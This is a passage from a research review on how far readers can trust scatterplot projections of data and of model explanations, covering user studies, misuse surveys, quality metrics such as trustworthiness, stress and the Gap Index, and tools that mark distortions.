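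Part of this advantage is built in, because the SHAP values contain the predicted risk and the records do not. Dividing patients into nine bands of predicted risk would be a fairer comparison. The wide range also depends heavily on one cluster of 140 patients. Without that cluster, the highest rate is 24.8 percent, and the gap shrinks to about 12 points.

Two other clusters had similar risks, but different factors contributed to their predictions. The average predicted risk of falling was 14.6 percent in the first and 15.2 percent in the second, and 13.8 and 13.6 percent of their patients fell, respectively. Rehabilitation and physical therapy contributed most to the predictions in the first cluster. Complex treatments contributed most in the second, where radiotherapy and chemotherapy also contributed. Schulte-Althoff and colleagues suggest checking mobility in the first group and the effects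 of treatment, such as fatigue, in the second, but they have not tested whether this would prevent falls. The nine clusters also overlap considerably, with a silhouette score of only 0.155.

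## Do analysts in general doubt projections too much or too little?

Analysts seem to doubt projections too much when they show a shapeless cloud and too little when they show clear clusters. They often accept the clusters, and the distances between them, without checking. Almost all of this evidence comes from projections of ordinary data rather than model explanations. The closest studies of explanations used other kinds of chart, and they found too much trust more often than too little.

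### Uncertainty about shapeless plots

The best evidence of doubt comes from *Dimensionality Reduction in the Wild* (Sedlmair, Brehmer and colleagues, 2012), which reports interviews held between 2010 and 2012 with 24 analysts in fields ranging from bioinformatics to journalism. The researchers judged 13 of the analysts to be closer to novices in the mathematics of dimensionality reduction, 8 to be experts and 3 to be in between. The novices were highly trained in their own fields, but they treated the methods as black boxes and could not always tell whether to trust the plots.

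These interviews and five published papers gave the researchers 27 examples of how people used dimensionality reduction. A recurring difficulty was that an analyst would draw a scatterplot, see a single blob, and not know whether the data had no clusters or the method had failed to show them. Some of the mathematical experts had the same problem.

One graduate student had 48 measurements of how each of about 300 people used a music-streaming service. She expected to find groups, such as people who replay the same songs and people who look for new ones. Her PCA plot showed only a blob, and she gave up looking for groups. Another student plotted 400 research topics with MDS and got a blob, then tried a different version of MDS and got another. She remained unsure whether the topics formed clusters.

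In a third case, doubting the plot would have been right. A machine-learning researcher used body sensors to record people walking, sitting and kneeling. When he reduced the data to two or three dimensions, the movements often overlapped. But a classifier he trained on about 30 dimensions usually distinguished them well. The plots had probably lost differences that were in the data.

Sedlmair and colleagues thought it worse for a user to assume that a blob means there are no clusters, but they do not report how many people did this.

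In 22 of the examples, people used dimensionality reduction to analyse data rather than to prepare it for another algorithm. The researchers judged that 13 of these attempts involved serious difficulty or uncertainty and that 6 failed. They recruited analysts through their own contacts, so the figures do not show how common such problems are. Some analysts failed for reasons unrelated to trust, such as needing something no existing method could do.

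In *Visualizing Dimensionally-Reduced Data* (2014), Brehmer, Sedlmair and colleagues looked more closely at ten of the same 24 analysts, who came from six fields. All ten wanted to check whether their data contained clusters. Eight tried to name the clusters, and six compared them with categories they already had, such as types of movement. When the clusters and categories did not match, the categories might not have been distinct, or the plot might have hidden the distinction, which is the same ambiguity analysts faced with a blob. Because the two papers draw on the same interviews, the second adds detail about when doubt arises but does not independently confirm the first.

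These analysts mainly used PCA, MDS and similar methods. Today's analysts more often use t-SNE and UMAP, which draw tighter clusters, so they probably see fewer blobs and have this kind of doubt less often.

### What people can read accurately

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, tested how well people could read plots made with 12 techniques. They used eight datasets of 151 to 1,083 points, each with known groups. Participants drew loops around points to complete four tasks:

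- find the clusters
- find the cluster that a marked point belongs to
- find the cluster nearest to a marked cluster
- find the densest cluster

The researchers scored the answers against the original data, so a participant who read a misleading plot correctly could still be wrong.

t-SNE and UMAP gave the best results for the first two tasks. Linear techniques, which, like PCA, make each axis a weighted mix of the original features, were better for comparing densities. No technique was best at everything. Before the experiment, Xia and colleagues had drawn 12 hypotheses from the research literature, and the results led them to reject five. Even well-informed expectations about these techniques can be wrong.

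The researchers chose datasets whose groups were visibly separate in at least one projection. That is reasonable for comparing techniques, but it means every dataset contained real groups. The experiment therefore could not show how often people see clusters in data that have none, which is the mistake one would expect from t-SNE's tendency to exaggerate.

### How 136 papers used projections

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews 136 papers on visual analytics, which combines computation with interactive charts. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31, although UMAP dates only from 2018. In 44 percent of the papers, the researchers gave no specific reason for choosing their technique.

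Jeon and colleagues use "misuse" to mean using a technique for a task that depends on structure the technique does not aim to preserve. Two coders identified what each paper's authors wanted to learn from the plot. If the authors did not say, the coders inferred it from the paper's case studies and user studies. For instance, if an analyst in a case study circled a cluster to investigate it, the coders counted the task as finding clusters.

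The coders sorted the tasks into seven types and used earlier research, including the experiment by Xia and colleagues, to decide which techniques suited each type. The table shows their decisions, with an example of each type for the imaginary lender.

| Task | Example question | Techniques coded as suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Finding neighbours | Which applicants are most like Ana? | t-SNE, UMAP |
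| Finding outliers | Does anyone have very unusual reasons for their score? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Finding clusters | Which applicants form groups? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Comparing distances between points | How much less like Ana is Carla than Ben? | PCA, MDS |
| Judging how separate known classes are | How distinct are approved and rejected applicants? | PCA, MDS |
| Comparing distances between clusters | Which other group is most like Ana's? | PCA, MDS |
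| Comparing densities | Which group's members are most alike? | PCA, MDS |

A paper counted as correct if all its techniques suited the task, as partial misuse if only some did, and as full misuse if none did. A paper that used only t-SNE to compare distances between clusters would count as full misuse.

Authors usually chose suitable techniques for the first three tasks but did much worse on the other four, for which they often used t-SNE or UMAP. t-SNE had the most misuses and UMAP the highest rate of misuse, but about half the uses of PCA and MDS were misuses too. The pattern was similar in papers published after influential guides to t-SNE and UMAP came out in 2016 and 2019.

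Authors who gave a reason often said that t-SNE or UMAP was faithful to the data, even when they used it to study properties it does not preserve. Some cited the original UMAP paper as evidence that UMAP preserves global structure. In one paper, the authors argued that t-SNE is stable because its optimisation is non-convex, but non-convexity allows t-SNE to stop at different local optima, which is a reason to expect instability.

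The review is good evidence that authors choose techniques carelessly, but weaker evidence that they reach false conclusions. The coders judged suitability by technique alone and ignored settings, so they would treat a t-SNE plot that started from a PCA layout the same as one that started from random positions. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that almost none of the studies they examined reported their settings. The coding also ignores later checks, so an author who noticed a gap in a t-SNE plot and then confirmed it in the original data could still count as misusing t-SNE.

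In other respects, the coding may be too lenient. It would count a paper as correct for relying on t-SNE or UMAP to find outliers, despite the weaknesses that Bergam and colleagues found.

Applying the categories required some judgement. The coders' initial agreement was 0.62, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and they resolved their disagreements through discussion.

### Plots as confirmation in four sciences

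In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) looked outside computer science. They analysed citations in 21,249 papers to find popular techniques, then closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. PCA was by far the most common technique in these 71. Researchers compared clusters with one another in 46 of them but discussed outliers in only 5.

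Scientists most often used the plots to confirm that their measurements could distinguish groups they already expected, and they took visible separation as evidence of this. In a study of honey, for example, researchers used PCA to plot readings from an "electronic tongue", a set of sensors that analyses liquids. They treated separate clusters as confirmation that the device could identify which flowers the honey came from.

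Researchers may doubt a projection when the groups they expect do not appear in it. In a study of turmeric, PCA did not clearly separate three species. The researchers suggested that PCA had failed to represent the original measurements, and they did not publish the plot. They then reported that another method, PLS-DA, did separate the species. But PLS-DA uses the species labels to construct its axes, so it is much more likely than PCA to separate them.

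Their suspicion of PCA may have been justified, since PCA can hide real groups. But researchers who question only disappointing plots tend to find the groups they expected, whether or not they are real.

Cashman and colleagues also found, without giving a count, that authors commonly interpreted the distances between clusters in plots that do not preserve them. Some authors labeled axes with names such as "UMAP1", and others ran statistical tests on the reduced data.

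One of their criticisms, that PCA is unsuitable for finding clusters, seems too broad. It is based partly on the results of Xia and colleagues. PCA can merge separate groups, but a clear gap in a PCA plot is real. Some of the authors they criticise may have been right about the clusters they found, even if PCA was a poor method for finding all of them.

The reviews by Cashman's and Jeon's groups are not fully independent, because Hyeon Jeon is an author of both. Both reviews also cover only published plots, and authors may have discarded many others that they distrusted.

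### Why analysts choose plots with clear clusters

Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of dimensionality reduction, six in visual analytics and the others in fields such as chemistry and computer vision.

Five of the 12 practitioners said they found it hard to choose a final plot because the results varied so much with the settings, and three of those five did not know how to choose the settings properly. But the interviews give little sign that these doubts made people more careful. Eight had adjusted the settings of t-SNE or UMAP by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or nice to look at, with well-separated groups. Four had done so without understanding what the settings did.

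A plot chosen because it shows separate groups is poor evidence that the groups are distinct. If the first attempt had shown them overlapping, the analyst might have kept making plots until they separated.

Some participants also chose techniques for reasons that had little to do with trust, so the number of people who use a technique is a poor measure of how many trust it. Three used UMAP because they thought reviewers might object to a less familiar technique. Five had received recommendations from colleagues, and two had asked ChatGPT, which suggested t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. One participant said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification".

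Jeon and colleagues then interviewed eight specialists in dimensionality reduction. All eight agreed that misuse persists despite many warnings, which is not surprising, since the researchers had recruited them from among authors who had written about the problem. Five partly blamed the polished software for t-SNE and UMAP, which makes those techniques more convenient than others. Two suggested that people are naturally biased towards well-separated clusters.

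Some evidence suggests a bias. Jeon and colleagues cite studies by Morariu and colleagues and by Doh and colleagues, both of which found that clear separation is an important influence on which projections people prefer.

An early version of the first study, *DumbleDR* (2021), discusses whether people might prefer attractive plots that misrepresent the data. The researchers thought their participants would have noticed such plots, because the group was broad and included experts, and because thumbnail images showed what the points represented. They also questioned whether a projection could show meaningful clusters that do not exist in the original data.

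The "impostor" datasets that Bergam and colleagues constructed suggest that a projection can at least come close, and an expert who saw only the plot could not tell.

Thumbnails would also help less with a projection of explanations. They could show that two photographs both contain horses, but not that a model recognised one by the animal and the other by a source tag in the corner. To check whether the points belong together, a reader would need to see the attributions as well.

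A preference for clear clusters could be a particular problem for projections of explanations, which often show more distinct groups than projections of the original data. If analysts mainly question plots without clear clusters, they may examine plots of explanations less carefully. This prediction is based on studies of other projections, and none of these researchers tested it.

### Trust in charts of SHAP values

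Two studies tested how people interpret feature contributions, though neither used a projection.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists as they examined a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used charts of SHAP values, and the other six used charts from a generalised additive model, which is simple enough that each feature's effect can be plotted directly.

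The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, the average age, which caused a spike in the predictions at 38. Four of the 11 participants identified this problem. Three noticed that two features contained the same information about education, and only one noticed that three job categories with different names were the same.

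The researchers also surveyed 197 data scientists. Across the two parts of the study, few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, despite having tutorials. They tended to favour deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious about it, and even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists were less likely to go along with the manipulated explanations.

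The reaction to the nonsensical explanations is the clearest sign of too much trust, because users with well-calibrated trust would have become much more cautious. The missed problems are weaker evidence, since someone can overlook a fault in a chart without trusting the chart.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) studied people who mostly had little practical knowledge of AI. Forty took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part online alone.

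Participants imagined they were lending money through a website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with a predicted risk of default for each. The colour of each cell showed how much that feature had raised or lowered the predicted risk, according to its SHAP value. After exploring the table, participants described in writing how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results. At each stage, they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of the features.

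| Stage | Average rating, moderated group | Average rating, crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the moderated group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the crowd workers answered 2.66. Guessing would have averaged 1.86. By the end, 63 percent of the moderated group and 72 percent of the crowd workers rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations.

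The crowd workers' ratings rose after they saw the explanations, although they could predict the model's output only slightly better than chance. The explanations therefore raised their confidence more than their knowledge justified. The final drop in ratings is less important, since people naturally lower their ratings after learning that they did badly on a test.

Chromik and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Collaris and colleagues, the developers of StrategyAtlas. Its participants did not question whether local explanations were valid, even when the researchers prompted them to.

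People might trust a projection less than a shaded table or bar chart. Tables and bar charts look familiar, so readers may assume they understand them. A scatterplot without meaningful axes is stranger, as the SUBPLEX interviews showed. But the initial confusion could disappear once someone explains the plot, and readers might then be as trusting as the participants in these two studies.

### Whether expertise helps

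Expertise appears to make some people more careful, but it does not reliably lead to correct use of projections. The studies also measured different kinds of expertise.

Experience in building models seems to help somewhat, since the more experienced data scientists observed by Kaur and colleagues were less easily fooled by nonsensical explanations. Analysts who knew the mathematics of dimensionality reduction were still uncertain about blobs. Their uncertainty was reasonable, because a blob is ambiguous, and an expert who recognises that is better calibrated than a novice who confidently concludes that there are no clusters.

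Experts also agree with one another more than novices do. Brehmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lewis and colleagues found this by asking both groups to rate two-dimensional plots of seven datasets, made with nine techniques. But consistent ratings are not necessarily accurate. If experts share a preference for well-separated clusters, they could consistently give high ratings to plots that exaggerate the separation.

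Professional knowledge of visualisation did not ensure correct use of projections. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers from visualisation journals and conferences, where one would expect authors and reviewers to know the limits of these techniques. Many of the authors still used t-SNE and UMAP for unsuitable tasks, and reviewers accepted their papers.

Doubt helps only if the analyst has a way to resolve it. The student with the music data recognised that her blob was ambiguous but had no way to find out what it meant. The practitioners who knew that settings could change a plot had too much freedom, and many chose the version they liked best.

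Feedback may work better than general warnings. The crowd workers studied by Chromik and colleagues barely changed their ratings when they wrote about the model or answered questions about it, but lowered them by about a point after seeing their results. Analysts rarely get such feedback from a projection. If a loan officer wrongly concludes from a wide gap that two groups of applicants have very different reasons for their scores, nothing in the plot will reveal the mistake.

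## Can a quality score tell a reader when to trust a plot?

A low quality score is a good reason to reject a plot, but a high score is not enough reason to trust one. Quality metrics compare a plot with the data behind it, so they can reveal some errors that a reader cannot see. However, each metric detects only some kinds of error, and researchers have made meaningless plots that score very well. They have tested the metrics on images, text, cells and sensor readings rather than attribution vectors, but the formulas work the same way on any table of numbers.

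### Scores for distances and neighbours

Stress, the quantity that MDS minimises, can also serve as a score for plots made with other methods. Normalised stress divides it by the squared original distances:

Normalised stress = √( Σ (δᵢⱼ − ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖)² / Σ δᵢⱼ² )

δᵢⱼ is the original distance between points i and j, and ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ is their distance on the page. A plot that matches every original distance scores 0. The best square layout of the four equally different applicants scores about 0.17.

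Two other metrics ignore distances and use ranks. The trustworthiness metric penalises false neighbours:

Trustworthiness = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ (rᵢⱼ − k)

Here n is the number of points and k is the number of neighbours checked for each point. The sum covers every case where j is one of i's k nearest neighbours in the plot but not in the data, and rᵢⱼ is j's rank by distance from i in the data, with i's nearest neighbour ranked 1. A false neighbour that is far from i in the data therefore lowers the score more than one just outside i's k nearest neighbours.

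Continuity penalises missing neighbours:

Continuity = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ (sᵢⱼ − k)

This sum covers every case where j is one of i's k nearest neighbours in the data but not in the plot, and sᵢⱼ is j's rank in the plot. If k is less than half of n, both metrics run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

Suppose five applicants, V to Z, have attribution vectors that differ only in the contribution of income. Both plots below place the applicants along a line so that the ranks are easy to check.

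| | V | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of income | −30 | −20 | 0 | +10 | +15 |
| Position in a plot with a false neighbour | −8 | −14 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Position in a plot with a missing neighbour | −30 | −20 | 0 | 35 | 18 |

With n = 5 and k = 1, the fraction before the sum is 2/30, or 1/15. V and W are each other's nearest neighbours in the data and in both plots, and so are Y and Z. Only X has the wrong nearest neighbour. In the data, X's neighbours from nearest to farthest are Y, Z, W and V.

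In the plot with the false neighbour, V appears as X's nearest neighbour although it is really the farthest. Its true rank is 4, so the trustworthiness metric is 1 − (4 − 1)/15 = 0.80. Y moves only to second place, so continuity is 1 − (2 − 1)/15 = 0.93.

In the plot with the missing neighbour, Y drops from nearest neighbour to fourth nearest, so continuity is 0.80. Z, the second nearest in the data, becomes the nearest, so the trustworthiness metric is 0.93. Both scores fall in both plots because each false neighbour in a neighbourhood of fixed size displaces a true one.

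These scores are easy to misread. A plot with random positions would score about 0.5 on the trustworthiness metric, not 0. Suppose also that each applicant's nearest neighbour in a plot of 10,000 applicants was their hundredth nearest before projection. Every match would be wrong, but with k = 1 the metric would be 1 − 99/9,998, or about 0.99. A plot can therefore score high even if the neighbours it shows are only fairly close in the original data, not the closest.

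### How resizing a plot changes its score

Enlarging a plot changes its normalised stress but not what a reader would learn from it. Doubling the size of the square of four applicants would raise its stress from 0.17 to 1, the same as for a plot that put all four on the same spot.

Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues (2025), in *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence*, tested how much this matters on 24 datasets. They used MDS as the benchmark because it minimises stress directly, so other methods should rarely beat it. They scored every plot at its default size and at ten times that size. They also tried scale-normalised stress, which scores each plot at the size that gives it the lowest stress. The table shows how often each method beat MDS.

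| Method | Normalised stress, default size | Normalised stress, ten times larger | Scale-normalised stress, either size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 4.2% | 83.3% | 14.2% |
| t-SNE | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| UMAP | 16.7% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| Random positions | 0% | 79.6% | 0% |

Smelser and colleagues rescored plots from an earlier survey of projection methods, covering five methods and 16 datasets. Switching from normalised stress to scale-normalised stress changed the ranking of the methods on every dataset. t-SNE ranked last 80 percent of the time under normalised stress, but second 80 percent of the time under scale-normalised stress.

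The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which t-SNE minimises, has the same flaw. Smelser and colleagues expected t-SNE to score best, MDS next and random positions worst. The divergence ranked them in that order in 92 percent of trials at the default size, but in only 68 percent at ten times the size. Choosing the best size for each plot before scoring it raised the figure to 97 percent.

The correction for stress is simple. The best size multiplies every distance on the page by:

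α = Σ δᵢⱼ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ / Σ ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²

(The paper prints the original distances in the denominator, which appears to be a slip.) The correction matters for explanations because their units are partly arbitrary. If the lender recorded contributions in hundreds of points instead of single points, t-SNE could draw the same plot, but its normalised stress would change. The trustworthiness metric and continuity use only ranks, so the change of units would not affect them.

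### Scores for clusters

A reader who wants to know whether a cluster is real needs a different kind of score. Jeon and colleagues' survey of unreliable projections recommends metrics designed for clusters, such as steadiness and cohesiveness. Steadiness measures how well clusters in the plot remain clusters in the original data, and cohesiveness measures how well clusters in the original data remain clusters in the plot. They are cluster-level versions of the trustworthiness metric and continuity.

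Other cluster metrics need labels. Distance consistency is the share of points that lie closer to the centre of their own class than to that of any other class. Neighbourhood hit is the share of a point's neighbours in the plot that have the same label as the point. Both can mislead if the labels do not correspond to groups in the data. For a plot of SHAP values, labels such as "approved" and "rejected" would make it too easy to do well on these metrics, because the SHAP values add up to the model's score, which decides the label.

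None of these metrics shows why an expected cluster is missing. The data may not contain it, the settings may be wrong, or the algorithm may have drawn it badly. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) separates these causes by checking t-SNE and UMAP before they draw the plot. Both algorithms first work out which points are neighbours and how strongly to link them, and the paper scores those links.

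Each point gets two scores, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the point's total link strength that goes to points with the same label. Recall is the share of the other points with that label that it links to. Suppose Ana is one of 50 applicants labeled "missed payments." If 90 percent of her link strength goes to that group, her precision is 0.9. If she links to 30 of the other 49 members, her recall is 0.61. A looser version of recall also counts members she reaches through a chain of links within the group, so her recall is 1 if such chains reach everyone.

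The researchers tried this on 19,029 nerve-fibre paths from brain scans, which experts had sorted into eight bundles. At t-SNE's default perplexity of 30, the plot broke bundles into pieces. Searching for the perplexity with the best balance of precision and recall gave 606. At that setting, the f-score, which combines the two measures, was 0.95 out of 1, but one bundle still had low recall. That bundle needed a perplexity of 1,331 to reach a score of 1. At such high settings, other bundles began to run together, so no single plot showed every bundle well.

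The method also exposed a drawing error. In one UMAP plot, one bundle appeared to split another in two. The split bundle had high recall, which meant that its members were all linked, and a second run with the same settings drew it in one piece.

In a third test, on 735 sensor recordings of six human activities, the links suggested about three groups instead of six. The activity labels matched the clusters poorly, and a better drawing would not have improved the match.

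This approach suits analysts who already know which groups to expect. Most people who plot explanations are looking for groups that nobody has labelled. They could use labels from a clustering algorithm, but van der Hoorn and colleagues advise against tuning the settings to match such labels, because that could impose clusters on data that have none.

### High scores for misleading plots

Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025), in *Necessary but not Sufficient*, set out to make bad plots with good scores. They trained one neural network to predict how a point's position would affect a quality score, and another to place the points where the predicted score was high. The resulting plots often looked obviously wrong, with points piled up at the edges. A standard graph-drawing algorithm then spread the points into more natural-looking shapes, such as rings and dumbbells, that had no basis in the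 data.

They ran 480 experiments on six datasets, starting from plots made with t-SNE, UMAP, MDS and Isomap, and calculated 17 metrics each time. In one t-SNE plot of human activities, the points collapsed towards a corner, but the trustworthiness metric fell by only 0.02. For handwritten digits, the real Isomap plot scored 0.76 on that metric and the fake scored 0.91.

Some metrics detected fakes more clearly. In slides from a talk, Telea (2025) shows a fake whose trustworthiness score fell only from 0.99 to 0.98, while its Jaccard similarity fell from 0.37 to 0.13. Jaccard similarity compares a point's neighbours in the data with its neighbours in the plot. It divides the number of points that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either. A point that is a neighbour only in the plot lowers the score just as much if it comes from just outside the true neighbourhood as if it comes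 from far away.

When Machado and colleagues faked scores on metrics based on neighbours, metrics based on distances often fell, so using both kinds is safer than using several of the same kind. They recommend distance consistency, neighbourhood hit, the share of true neighbours, and the correlation between original and plotted distances. But no single metric caught every fake, and distance consistency and neighbourhood hit need labels.

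These fakes took deliberate effort, and the researchers consider it unlikely, though possible, that an ordinary algorithm would produce one. A milder version of the problem is more plausible. An analyst who tries dozens of settings and keeps the highest-scoring plot may pick one with flaws the score doesn't detect. The method for making fakes also worked poorly on a dataset with only 57 features, which the researchers attribute to their neural network being too large for it. Many tables of attributions are about that size or smaller, so the fakes may be more relevant to image models than to credit models.

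Some misleading plots score well even though nobody has manipulated them. In *Mind the Gaps*, Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) scattered 3,000 points at random over an almost flat square. PCA reproduced the square correctly, but t-SNE at its default perplexity produced clumps separated by empty spaces. The t-SNE plot still scored 0.9999 on the trustworthiness metric and had a stress of only 0.02. The points had barely changed places, so metrics computed from the points did not detect gaps that a reader would notice immediately.

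The researchers proposed a Warping Index that measures the gaps themselves. It was 0.001 for the PCA plot and 0.78 for the t-SNE plot, where 0 is perfect. They developed it into the Gap Index in *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (Ros, Arleo and Paulovich, 2026). To calculate the index, software joins the points in the plot into a mesh of triangles with no points inside them. It then finds the triangle that the same three points form in the original data, and compares each triangle's share of the total area. With a for the share in the plot and b for the share in the data, the formula simplifies to:

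Gap Index = Σ |a − b| / Σ max(a, b)

If two triangles each make up 50 percent of the total area in the data but 80 and 20 percent in the plot, the index is (0.3 + 0.3) / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.46.

In a harder test, Ros and colleagues used MDS to plot 5,000 random points from a 200-dimensional ball, then gradually moved the points to open false gaps. The Gap Index rose from 0.44 to 0.75, while the trustworthiness metric, continuity and stress barely changed.

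The Gap Index can also miss distortions. The square plot of four equally different applicants splits into two triangles of equal area, and the corresponding triangles in the data also have equal areas. The index is therefore 0, a perfect score, although the plot makes some pairs look more alike than others. When all the original distances are similar, as they can be for attributions with a column for every pixel, the index mostly reflects how crowded the points are in the plot.

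A plot with a bad Gap Index can still be useful. When the researchers plotted a digit classifier's activations, t-SNE scored 0.81 and MDS scored 0.63, where lower is better. They note that analysts may still prefer t-SNE for its clearly separated clusters. A bad score is a reason not to interpret the width of the gaps, but it doesn't show whether the groups exist.

### Scores under small changes to the data

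A plot can score well on one set of data and look quite different if the data change slightly. Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026) test for this in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*. They resample the points, duplicate some outliers or add random noise, then draw and score a new plot. They repeat this ten times at each of several strengths of change and plot a curve, called a sensitivity profile, that shows how a score responds as the changes get larger.

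They applied the method to five datasets: photographs of objects, handwritten digits, newsgroup posts, blood cells and cells from a worm. t-SNE generally scored higher than UMAP on the trustworthiness and continuity metrics, but its plots could still be unstable. In the blood-cell data, duplicating 2 percent of the points mixed two types of cell more thoroughly in the t-SNE plot.

The worm data showed why an average can hide such changes. When the researchers duplicated outliers equal to 10 percent of the data, average continuity in PCA plots fell from 0.87 to 0.76 among the 10 percent of cells whose scores varied most. Even duplicates equal to 1 percent of the data obscured several paths of cell development that had been visible in the original PCA plot.

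MDS scored better than PCA overall and was more stable, but its original plot showed fewer of those paths. The metrics measured how well the plots preserved distances and neighbours, but did not measure whether a person could see the important pattern. Hasan and colleagues therefore set no universal threshold for an acceptable change.

The method would suit explanations well, although the paper does not test it on any. Repeated SHAP runs and retrained models already give slightly different vectors for the same people. An analyst could plot and score each set of vectors, which would test variation that actually occurs instead of artificial noise.

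### One score for thousands of points

A loan officer usually wants to know about a particular cluster, but a score for the whole plot mostly reflects the applicants outside it. Suppose 200 of 10,000 applicants form a cluster with an average trustworthiness score of 0.5, no better than if they had been placed at random, while the others average 0.99. The score for the whole plot would still be 0.98. Similarly, the nerve fibre plot had an f-score of 0.95 even though one bundle was poorly connected.

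Most neighbour metrics start with a score for each point, so software could report the average for any group the user selects. SUBPLEX, for example, could show this average when a user draws a loop around some points. Trustworthiness would then show whether the plot had placed points in the group that don't belong there, and continuity would show whether it had placed the group's true neighbours elsewhere. This would be more useful than a score for the whole plot, but it still wouldn't show whether the gap around the group was real.

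### Bad attributions with perfect scores

Quality metrics use only the original vectors and their positions on the page, not the model. If the vectors misdescribe the model, a plot that reproduces them faithfully will still get a high score.

Suppose a software error swapped the contributions of debt and missed payments for every applicant. Ana's vector would change from (+20, −15, −75, −10) to (+20, −75, −15, −10), and her explanation would be wrong. But the distance between any two applicants would stay the same, because it would be calculated from the same differences in a different order. The plot would look identical, and its stress, trustworthiness, continuity and Gap Index would not change.

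A score can also miss losses that occur before the final drawing step. If an analyst compresses the vectors with PCA and then plots them with UMAP, a score calculated against the compressed vectors does not measure what PCA discarded. The analyst should calculate the score against the full vectors, or at least state which vectors the score uses.

Checking the attributions requires a test on the model itself, like the one Lapuschkin and colleagues ran with the source tags.

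### Do scores change readers' trust?

No published study appears to have tested whether showing people a quality score changes how much they trust a projection or makes their trust better calibrated. Machado and colleagues describe earlier experiments that compared metrics with the projections people chose. Those experiments can show whether a metric matches people's preferences, but not whether seeing the score helps them recognise a bad plot.

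A quality score alone may not help readers much. Heulot, Fekete and Aupetit (2017), in *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts*, point out that colouring points by their stress warns users of a problem without showing what kind it is. Readers might also accept a high score too easily, especially if it has a name like "trustworthiness".

An experiment could settle this by showing people faithful and distorted plots of the same explanations, with and without scores. It should include distorted plots with high scores, since those are where a score could do harm.

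## Does showing where a plot is distorted help?

Marking errors on a projection can help people read it more accurately. The few studies that have tested this used ordinary data instead of model explanations, and they do not show whether the markings make people trust the faithful parts of a plot more than the distorted parts. Jeon and colleagues found that research on unreliable projections focuses heavily on inventing new reduction techniques, with little work on interpreting or evaluating them.

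The case for marking errors on the plot is that a single score cannot show where they are. Aupetit (2017) warns in *Reflections on Dimensionality Reduction for Visual Analytics* that users may trust distorted plots blindly or not at all unless they have outside knowledge to check them against.

### Colours for missing and false neighbours

Readers may want to check separately whether the patterns they see are real and whether the plot hides others. Ros and colleagues note that most quality metrics mix the two questions. Lespinats and Aupetit (2011) introduced *CheckViz*, which separates missing neighbours from false ones. It colours each place on the plot by the amount of each error there, and equal changes in error look like roughly equal changes in colour.

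Aupetit draws three kinds of conclusion from the colours. A cluster without distortion exists in the original data. An overlap between two classes is real if it contains no false neighbours, because a false overlap can only appear when the projection places distant points close together. A gap is real if the points around it have no missing neighbours. A loan officer could use this last rule to confirm that Ana's group and Carla's are separate, although the colours would not show how far apart they are.

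Lespinats and Aupetit hope to stop people from over-interpreting plots. Their supporting examples show what the colours can reveal but not how well readers use them.

Two practical problems could limit the method. First, analysts usually want to use colour for something else, such as the model's output or one feature's contribution. Second, some plots, like the cell plots that Lause and colleagues examined, contain errors almost everywhere. Flagging every lost neighbour would cover such a plot in warnings, and readers could not tell the serious errors from the minor ones.

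CheckViz also shows that a group has missing neighbours, but not where they are. With a tool from Utrecht University, the user can select a group of points and see its missing neighbours highlighted elsewhere in the plot. The tool's developers used it to compare several projection methods, including LAMP, which SUBPLEX uses.

### Original distances from a chosen point

ProxiViz lets the user choose a point and colours the rest of the plot by distance from it in the original space. If the loan officer chose Ana, the colours would show that Ben is close to her and Carla is far away, wherever the plot had put them. *Distances, Neighborhoods, or Dimensions?*, an interactive guide to reading projections, does something similar when the reader hovers over an item.

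In a controlled experiment, Heulot and colleagues found that people were more accurate at local tasks, such as identifying outliers and clusters, with ProxiViz than with a plain scatterplot. This is some of the best evidence that showing distortion helps, because the experiment measured people's accuracy rather than how they felt about the plot.

However, ProxiViz needs a reasonable layout to begin with. Aupetit argues that people spot patterns easily only when position and colour roughly agree. In a random layout, the points most like Ana would be scattered across the page, and the officer would have to search for them.

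The tool Probing Projections also shows how the plot would look if the distances from a chosen point were more accurate. It works with MDS plots, whose hidden errors can inspire "false confidence", according to *Probing Projections* (2015), the project page of UCLAB, the research group behind the tool.

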